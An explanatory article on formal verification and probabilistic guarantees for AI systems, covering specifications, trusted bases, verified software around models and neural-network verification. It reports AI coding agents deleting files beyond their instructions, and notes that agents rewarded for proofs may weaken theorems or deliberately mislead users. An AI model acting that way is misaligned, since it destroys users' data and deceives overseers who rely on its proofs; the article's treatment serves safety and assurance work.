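# Formal verification and probabilistic guarantees for advanced AI systems

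## What a guarantee about an AI system says

Formal verification uses checkable mathematics to prove that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise requirement. Chip makers and software companies use it where an error would have serious consequences. Safety engineers also use probability bounds, which put an upper limit on how often a machine will fail. Both kinds of result are guarantees. A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a specified property, or has it with at least a specified probability, if stated assumptions hold.

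Researchers have wanted such guarantees for AI systems for at least a decade. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggested running AI systems on verified software and also verifying the designs of the AI systems themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several programmes that aim for systems that provably meet their specification, or meet it with a provable probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave one family of these programmes the name "guaranteed safe AI". What any of these programmes could deliver depends on exactly how its guarantee is worded.

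### The conditional form

Every guarantee has the same skeleton:

> If the assumptions A hold, then system S has property P.

In the probabilistic version, S has P with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the largest chance of failure that the guarantee allows.

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) starts from the formula M ⊨ P, which means that M satisfies P. For example, M might be a program whose parts share resources, and P the property that those parts never all get stuck waiting for one another. Few programs run alone, so engineers add a description of the surroundings, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P. For a system that has learned from data, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data the system has not yet received. E and D are among the assumptions. If they are false, the conditional is still true, but it can no longer be used to conclude anything about the system.

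The well-known verification of the seL4 microkernel shows how to state a guarantee's property together with its assumptions. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In their abstract, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) state that the C code always follows its abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct.

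### One folder, several promises

For example, a user named Ana might want her AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, to delete files only inside a folder called scratch. A small conventional program, the gate, receives each deletion request and either carries it out or refuses. A first attempt at a guarantee might be that, if the operating system works as documented, the gate deletes only files whose path (written address) begins with "/ana/scratch".

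That property is too weak. The path "/ana/scratch-backup/thesis" begins with the same characters, so a gate that satisfies P can still allow the thesis to be deleted. Earlier versions of a real file tool for AI systems had this flaw. They could give access to unintended files when the start of a path matched an allowed folder, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

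Suppose that Ana repairs the wording so that the path must lead through the folder scratch. A link inside scratch can still point to a folder somewhere else. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records that flaw in the same tool, also since fixed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that an agent deleted the files in September 2026 after mishandling such links. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent had explicit instructions to change only a test copy, and the deletion took 103 seconds. A better property therefore refers to the file's location after the gate has followed every link. Even this property allows the gate to overwrite a file outside scratch with blanks, since overwriting is not deleting, and it does not protect files inside scratch that Ana still needs.

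What a guarantee covers also depends on S, even when P stays the same. A proof about the gate covers only the requests that reach it. If the agent can also type commands directly into the operating system, it can delete files without making a request, and the guarantee about the gate will still be true. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) records a user's report that a coding tool, while clearing a project's cache, ran a command that erased a whole drive. Even Ana's crude first property would have ruled out that command if someone had proved it for everything the tool could execute.

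Assumptions can weaken a guarantee just as easily. The gate checks a path and then deletes the file, and between those two steps another program could replace a folder with a link. Ana can assume that no other program does this, which makes the proof easier, but someone then has to ensure that the assumption holds. She could even assume that the agent never asks for a deletion outside scratch, but the proof would then be trivial and useless.

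A probabilistic guarantee should state what the probability applies to, such as a single request or a thousand requests. If each request has at least a 99.9% chance of going right, the chance that a thousand independent requests all go right is at least 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Dijkstra applied the same calculation to programs in *Notes on Structured Programming*. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N.

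The specification is the precise statement of what is allowed, the P in all these variants. Ana's took three attempts, though it covered only one verb and one folder. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, argues that most systems have no coherent specification and perhaps cannot have one. Galois spent several years formalising the PDF document format, but its final specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. The essay hypothesises that, given a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". If AI makes proofs cheap, the specification would remain the hard part.

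### Proof against test

Trying the gate out would not guarantee that it works, because testing, as Dijkstra argued, can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2 to the power 54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know which ones they would ask for.

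A proof avoids this problem by using the system's structure. If the gate's code contains exactly one delete instruction, and the program can reach it only after the location check has succeeded, the proof covers every path anyone could type. Such a proof requires access to the code. Dijkstra held that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while it remains a black box.

A recent experiment applied both methods to the same program. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent ran the library on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors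 in the verified code, but two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, though the result is partly due to Lean's design, which rules out many memory errors before anyone proves a theorem. The one-gigabyte theorem also covers only data that the library itself has compressed, so it does not apply to a file crafted by an attacker.

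### What a proof rests on

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification. It is sound if every property it confirms does hold, and complete if it can confirm every property that holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound. More usefully, Ana's verifier might reject any gate that follows links. It would be incomplete, because it would reject some safe gates, but she could rely on every approval. When safety matters, people usually give up completeness before soundness. Testing a sample of inputs is unsound, because it can pass a faulty gate.

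The soundness of a guarantee depends on its trusted base, which is everything that has to be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base for that kernel. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the axioms of the logic, and the program that checked the proof. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe and that no device writes over the kernel's memory. The base can shrink. Klein and colleagues had to assume in 2009 that the compiler was correct, but for some processors this is no longer necessary because an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. Some assumptions will always remain, because a proof about code cannot prevent events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, which would void the proof's predictions.

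The proof checker is normally the least worrying item, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. A computer can check the proof by inspecting each step in turn, but whoever writes it has to choose the steps. With ten plausible moves at each of fifty steps, there are 10 to the power 50 possible sequences, and the checker has to read only one of them. Good mathematicians don't search blindly, so this figure exaggerates their work. Because checking is so much easier, nobody needs to trust the author of a proof, which matters a great deal for AI. For example, anyone who doubts the ten agents behind lean-zip can run the checker again.

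Checkers occasionally fail. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel, the core that checks every proof, to accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces extracts from the developers' account. A bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, revealed the flaw. The disproof also passed a week-old version of a second, independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Two checkers are still much better than one, since the false proof needed a separate flaw in each. But unless someone guards against it, a powerful search for proofs can also find flaws in the checker.

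The larger limit is that the easy part of checking covers only whether the steps prove the theorem as written. A computer cannot confirm that "inside scratch" means what Ana meant, or that nothing else on her machine is changing links. The seL4 project advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

### Three meanings of "99.9% safe"

Probabilistic guarantees bring a further ambiguity, because the same percentage can stand for quite different claims.

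A guarantee may give a probability calculated from a model of the system, which describes how each part behaves and how likely that behavior is. For example, if each of two filters misses 3% of forbidden deletions, and their misses are independent, both miss the same deletion 0.09% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form: two independent components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is open to dispute. Two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same deletions, and the rate at which both miss could then be as high as 3%.

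A probabilistic guarantee may come from sampling. A tester who runs 2,995 randomly chosen tasks and sees no forbidden deletions can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run of that length would occur at most 5% of the time. Without a stated confidence level, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million safe miles, one can conclude that a driverless car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one in a million, a clean million miles would still happen about 37% of the time, so the conclusion has only 63% confidence.

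The probability may instead be a degree of belief, which is how sure a particular person is, given their evidence. For example, an engineer who has read the gate's code and incident history might bet at 999 to 1 that it will make no forbidden deletion this year. A degree of belief can include doubts that a model leaves out. Suppose instead that the model gives a 99.9% chance of safety, but the engineer is only 90% sure the model is right and would put the chance at 50% if it is wrong. Her degree of belief is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95%. Her probability of failure is about fifty times the model's, even though she and the model's author may both have reasoned correctly.

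### Systems that nobody wrote as rules

Ana's gate is easy to verify because a programmer wrote it to do something she could describe. The AI model behind the agent is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so there is no design document to verify the network against. Dijkstra's remedy of looking inside the box helps little here. Every weight can be inspected, but as Wing observes, the network as a whole amounts to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write.

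Researchers in formal methods use the name "verified AI" for the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ (phi), and checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it doesn't, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. With AI, all three inputs are hard to supply. In a car that brakes by itself when its camera detects an obstacle, S includes the network that interprets the images. That network may have 60 million weights, and a single colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values. The environment is traffic, and no designer can list in advance who will be on the road or what they will do. If E permits every conceivable manoeuvre by other drivers, some crash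 is always possible, so verification always fails. If Φ requires the network to recognise pedestrians, it needs a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks, which no one has. Engineers can avoid needing that definition by stating the requirement for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from any object, and working back to what the network must get right, but they still need a model of the environment.

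*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes ordinary software, which programmers prove correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, from AI systems, which act in surroundings that their designers know only in part. Developers usually fill the gap with data, treating a finite set of labelled examples as the definition of correct behaviour. Wing argues that this can make a proof circular, because its assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, in which case the proof inherits any errors in them. She suggests testing those assumptions with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description of the data small enough for people to inspect and refining it from there.

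Anyone who gives a guarantee about an AI system therefore has to state what it covers (the network, the software around it, or the world in which they act), which assumptions it depends on, and who can check those assumptions. The guarantee for Ana's gate covers one small program. It depends on the operating system working and on no other program swapping links at the wrong moment. A competent administrator can check both assumptions.

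## Proofs about the software that surrounds an AI model

An AI model on its own is a file of numbers. Other programs load it, pass it text, carry out the actions it outputs and stop outsiders from copying it. These programs include servers, operating systems, permission checks such as Ana's gate, encryption libraries, and the compilers that translate all of these into instructions for a processor. Unlike the model, they consist of rules that people wrote in a language with a defined meaning, which a verifier needs.

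### One proof, step by step

Suppose that Ana's gate finds a file by starting in the scratch folder and going down one folder at a time. To delete "drafts/old/notes", it looks for "drafts" in scratch, then for "old" in drafts, then for "notes" in old:

```
delete(path):
    here = scratch
    for each name in path:
        if name is "." or "..": refuse
        next = the entry called name in here
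        if next is missing or is a link: refuse
        here = next
    if here is an ordinary file: remove here
    otherwise: refuse
```

The name ".." stands for the folder above the current one, and "." for the current folder. "Refuse" ends the function without changing anything.

To prove that this function removes files only inside scratch, a programmer first writes a precondition, P, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, Q, which must be true when it ends. Here P is that scratch exists, that every entry in a folder (apart from the two special names) is either a link or something stored directly inside that folder, and that no other program changes the folders while the function runs. Q is that the function has either refused or removed exactly one file, which was inside scratch. Logicians write this claim as {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds and the code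 C runs to its end, Q holds afterwards.

The loop makes this awkward, because a path can contain any number of names. The programmer therefore needs an invariant, I, a statement that is true before the loop and remains true after every pass through it. Finding one is often the hard part of a proof. For the gate, I is "here is scratch, or something inside scratch", and the claim then splits into three small ones:

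1. P implies I at the start. The variable "here" begins as scratch, so this is immediate.
2. If I is true before a pass and the gate does not refuse, I is true after it. The new value of "here" is neither a link nor a special name, so by P it is stored directly inside the old value. Anything stored inside scratch, or inside one of its subfolders, is inside scratch.
3. If I is true when the names run out, Q follows. The only "remove" instruction acts on "here", which is an ordinary file and so cannot be the scratch folder itself. By I, it is inside scratch.

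The argument in step 2 doesn't depend on the length of the path, so it holds for three names or three million. {P} C {Q} doesn't guarantee that the code finishes, so that needs a separate argument. Here the code finishes because each pass uses up one name and a path has finitely many names.

A proof tool can generate the three claims from the code and the programmer's statements. The proof checker accepts the theorem only when each claim has a valid proof. If the programmer had forgotten to refuse "..", step 2 would fail. When "here" is scratch and the name is "..", the next value of "here" would be Ana's home folder, and many tools would print that case.

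P can still be false on a real machine. On Linux, an administrator can use a bind mount to make a folder from elsewhere appear inside scratch. The mounted folder isn't a link, so the gate enters it and deletes its contents. The theorem remains true, but P is based on a simpler file system than Ana's.

### From source code to machine code

The proof also concerns source code, which a compiler must translate before a processor can run it, and compilers have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this problem in zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. If the compiler mistranslates the program, the evidence applies to the mistranslated version. The researchers gave an AI agent up to four hours with each known bug in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, to find out which ones could affect programs written in the language Rust. They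 kept only the bugs for which the agent produced a valid Rust program that went wrong when they ran it.

One way around the problem is to prove the theorem about the binary, the file of machine instructions that actually runs, rather than the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two reasons for doing so: the compiler no longer has to be trusted, and one model of the processor works for programs in every language. The proofs are much longer, however, which until recently made the approach unattractive.

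Proofs can now cover software that writes new machine code while it runs. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents a small engine of this kind for running JavaScript, the language of web pages, with a proof that it never crashes, whatever its input. The proof is hard because it must cover instructions that do not exist until someone supplies a program. It relies on a mathematical model of a Linux process, in which the process crashes exactly when it reaches a state that allows no further step. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks.

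### 123 libraries

The AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, have carried out the largest project of this kind so far. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 22 October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes an input to the library. The project kept the tests' definition of failure but covered every input instead of only the ones tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each compiled program exits normally on any input under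 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted them.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The program is a RISC-V binary. RISC-V is an open processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set, while most servers use x86 or Arm chips.
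- It runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, and contains all the library code it needs in one file.
- Linux behaves as the model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.
- Data enters through one of the 239 entry points. An application that calls the same library's functions in another order is outside the theorem.

These conditions exclude most of the ways an AI company would use the libraries. A server that handles many users at once has many threads. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists threading, code loaded from separate files, and hardware faults among the risks that the proofs do not address. The theorem is still far stronger than the fuzz tests it replaces, because it covers every input up to the size limit.

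Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026) in a few weeks. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need almost six years to read them all, so in practice only the proof checker will ever read most of them. A typical binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET.

Failed proof attempts were useful too. If a library could crash, it was impossible to prove that it couldn't, and the failed attempt pointed to the fault. Claude found hundreds of errors this way that years of fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a library needed fixes, the theorem applies only to the fixed version, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

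EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also published specifications for entry points it could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a larger set of attempts. Outsiders can recheck the published proofs, and some have started to build on them. *Pre-QED* (2026) uses them as material for studying how to specify the environment in which a program runs.

### Set against seL4

The seL4 microkernel was for years the standard example of how much work verification takes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. By comparison, a few weeks for 123 libraries looks like a reduction in effort by a factor of hundreds.

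The two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel does what its specification describes in every case. Writing that specification took experts years. The other project proved freedom from crashes, which doesn't require specifying what a library should do. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass this kind of proof unless an assertion caught the error.

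Other results from 2026 are more like seL4, and suggest that much of the fall in price is real. Anthropic's project also included a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal, in the machine code that Arm processors run. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages.

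AI agents have also produced a proof about an operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the proof, which covers xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled file. It establishes that the kernel never crashes and that a few programs running on it behave correctly. The theorems do not yet cover liveness (every program eventually makes progress) or non-interference (one program cannot learn another's data). A company guarding its model's weights would care most about non-interference, which a kernel can lack even if it never crashes.

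### Where verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) with machine-checked proofs. Testing and code review found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. The bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings, mostly where verified code met unverified code. For example, a verified program may hand a message to an unverified routine that sends it over the network. The program's proof then relies on the unproven assumption that the routine sends the message intact.

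*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the same type of fault, a buffer overflow, in the Lean runtime that the verified library lean-zip relies on.

Machine models can also be wrong. Besides 11 bugs in the kernel, the xv6 project found one in the official-style description of RISC-V that its theorems depend on, and another in the tool that translates this description into Lean. A mistake in such a model is worse than a mistake in one program because it affects every proof that uses the model. Proof checkers fail least often, but in July Lean's kernel accepted a false Collatz proof.

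Sometimes people believe a proof covers more than it does. Two companies, Nethermind and Succinct Labs, used Lean to verify all the core components of a zkVM called SP1 Hypercube. The Ethereum Foundation later published the limitations the verifiers had known about, along with gaps discovered only afterwards, and recommended that the field describe its results more carefully.

In none of these cases did the verified code itself violate its theorem, so engineers can aim their tests at what the theorems assume. One example is *Keel* (2026), a verified program that would run inside the Linux kernel and check proofs that other programs are safe to run there. Its developers had already proved that it never accepts a bad proof, but they also fed it about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs to test the theorem's assumptions, such as that a real compiler treats the code as their model does. Keel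 never crashed or leaked memory. The same inputs exposed five bugs in a comparable checker from another project.

### The specification becomes the bottleneck

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification common. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but this does no harm when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. A year of results has largely confirmed the economic part of this forecast.

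However, a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling, and they distinguish two kinds of error.

One problem is that the formal model may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude to formally describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Theorems about mismatched descriptions would be true but would not apply to the software. Translating the code by fixed rules avoids much of this problem, as does verifying the compiled binary directly.

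The other is that the specification does not match what people want, which no mechanical translation can fix. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark that gives deliberately false steps to AI systems that turn ordinary mathematics into formal statements. One false step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the step faithfully except that it declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. A person skimming the formal version could miss the mistake because the symbols are all correct and in the right order.

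This kind of error seems to be common. In another cited study, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The computer accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Software specifications written by language models left out assumptions about the input or accepted wrong outputs, and other language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures. Rewarding an agent for completing proofs can make the problem worse, because the easiest way to complete a proof is often to weaken the theorem. An AI system could also weaken a theorem deliberately to mislead its users.

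Even a careful, correct specification can be too weak. The lean-zip theorem, as Lean published it, requires only that decompressing a compressed file return the original. A program that merely copied every file unchanged would satisfy it. Nobody would write such a program in practice, but only because everyone knows that compression is meant to make files smaller.

The problem is arguably smaller than this suggests, because good specifications sometimes take no effort to write. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing fuzz tests. In an earlier Theorem project, *lf-lean*, a program generated the specifications for 1,276 translations from Rocq into Lean without human judgement, since a translation was correct if it was equivalent to the original. Theorem estimates that people would have needed two and a half person-years to verify the translations. Where a trusted older version of a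 program exists, the specification can require the new version to behave the same way.

Yet someone still has to establish how the older version behaves. In one part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal account of CPython, the standard implementation. CPython is a large program without a complete mathematical definition, so the two were compared by running them on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95%, and the remaining 850 or so disagreements were all known edge cases. The evidence that the formal account matches CPython is therefore statistical, even though the interpreter is proved to follow that account.

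How much people have to read is another measure of the difficulty. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Nobody needs to read the proof, but the 26,000 lines have to be trusted, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result. They are three times as long as all of seL4's C code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that older projects such as seL4 earned their standing partly through years of peer review and use by others, which cannot keep pace with proofs produced by the million lines. Keles recommends naming the verified properties instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". Ana's gate would then be described as "verified to delete nothing outside scratch, if nobody has mounted another folder there", which is clumsy, but she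 can see from it what to check.

### Inside the permissions

Security specialists consider this work useful but not the top priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what would most improve AI security. They placed formal verification of security properties, such as proofs that an AI system cannot copy itself or its data out without permission, ninth in importance, behind frameworks for deciding what AI agents may do, which came third. That order fits the evidence on specifications, since a proof that the gate enforces Ana's rules is of little use until she has good rules.

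A verified container can be a strong safeguard. It is software proven to confine an agent to certain files, programs and network connections. The proof holds for every sequence of requests the agent could make, so it needs no assumption about the neural network inside. Even if the network were badly trained, influenced by an attacker, or cleverer than the people who built the container, it still could not reach the files outside as long as the trusted base is sound.

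A proof that the container is correct does not show that the agent will use its access honestly or wisely. Suppose that Ana also lets the agent answer her email, through a gate that has been proved to send messages only to people in her address book. The agent could tell a colleague that a meeting has been cancelled when it hasn't, or promise a client a discount that Ana never approved. The gate would send both messages without violating the theorem, because both go to permitted addresses. Ana could approve every message herself, but then she would be doing most of the work. To block only the harmful ones, the gate would need a formal definition of a false or unwise message, and no one has written one.

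## Proofs about what a neural network will output

The agent's false messages come from its neural network, so ruling them out would take a proof about the network's own outputs. Researchers usually state the problem like this:

> For every input x in a region X, the network's output f(x) lies in an allowed set Y.

X corresponds to the precondition of a program proof and Y to the postcondition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-used example called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to choose which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers about the situation and produces five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. X might be a range of positions and speeds, and Y might be every combination of scores that does not lead to a particular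 turn.

For networks that label images, the usual property is local robustness. X contains every picture that differs from a given photo by at most ε in each pixel value, and Y contains the outputs that give the photo's correct label the highest score. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can change by at most one brightness level, X contains about 10 to the power 1,465 pictures, far too many to test.

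### A network small enough for paper

Most of these networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is called a ReLU. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The output y is the distance between x1 and x2, so it cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this from the arithmetic alone.

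Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, works out a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak. For y to reach 2, x1 would have to exceed x2 by 1 while x2 exceeded x1 by 1, which is impossible. The method does not detect this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores the relationship between them.

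Splitting the problem into cases restores the connection. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.

The verifier can also prove this without splitting. Let z = x1 − x2. Between z = −1 and z = 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2. Similarly, h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1. Replacing a bent function with straight lines that enclose it is called relaxation, and carrying such bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. This method is sound because the lines always enclose the true values, but it is incomplete.

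With a third neuron, the relaxation can fall short. Let h3 = max(0, z − ½), and let the output be t = h1 − 2h3, which has a true maximum of ½ at z = ½. Interval arithmetic gives t ≤ 1. The relaxation also needs a line below h3, and any line a(z − ½) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice, a = ¼, gives t ≤ ¾. This is still above the true maximum, so the verifier splits on the sign of z. If z is negative, h1 is 0 and t ≤ 0. If z is zero or more, h1 equals z, and a slope of ½ gives t ≤ z − (z − ½) = ½.

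This alternation is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak, it splits on one neuron and computes a new bound for each half. It drops a branch once the bound is strong enough to prove the property there, and stops if it finds an actual input that violates the property. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs this procedure on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to choosing the slopes by optimisation, and the β refers to using the condition from each split (such as z ≥ 0) to tighten the bounds.

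### Why the cases multiply

Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there can be up to 2^300 cases. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them, but no known method does so for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates such a property is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody has a reliably fast method for finding them, and a fast method for one of these problems would lead to fast methods for all the others.

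The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and the puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the requirement fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each requirement, and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, all the neurons can output 0 at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. One of the competition's test sets contains 100 puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, so the theorem, which describes the worst case, is a poor guide to typical difficulty.

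The theory is less encouraging for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is a text that makes a given text-classifying transformer answer "yes". This question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it. If the text may have at most n symbols, the problem is NP-complete when its difficulty is measured against n. If the length is unlimited but the transformer computes with numbers of a fixed size, as real computers do, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow exponentially or worse. These results rule out a verification method that is automatic, sound, complete and always fast. A verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and researchers build this kind for large networks.

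### What the tools can prove

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The next two tools each solved just under 80%.

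| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice stays within set limits | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small changes to a picture | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to a picture | 177 of 200 |
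| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. Several tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each.

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems about them. This is partly because the organisers of that test removed the problems that a simple method could already solve, while some of the VGG16 problems involve changing only a single pixel. Transformers are also harder to bound because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if two such quantities are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but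 interval arithmetic would still allow it to be −1.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have provable bounds, but this makes the network somewhat less accurate. One such classifier labels 84% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the test pictures keep the correct label when every pixel value can change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network that had to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

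Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and Vibecheck never did. A false claim of proof can be detected only if the answer is known in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the test's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false claim.

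Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds its numbers when it runs. A small independent program checks each Lean proof, whereas anyone who relies on a result from one of these verifiers has to trust the whole verifier. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Up to language models

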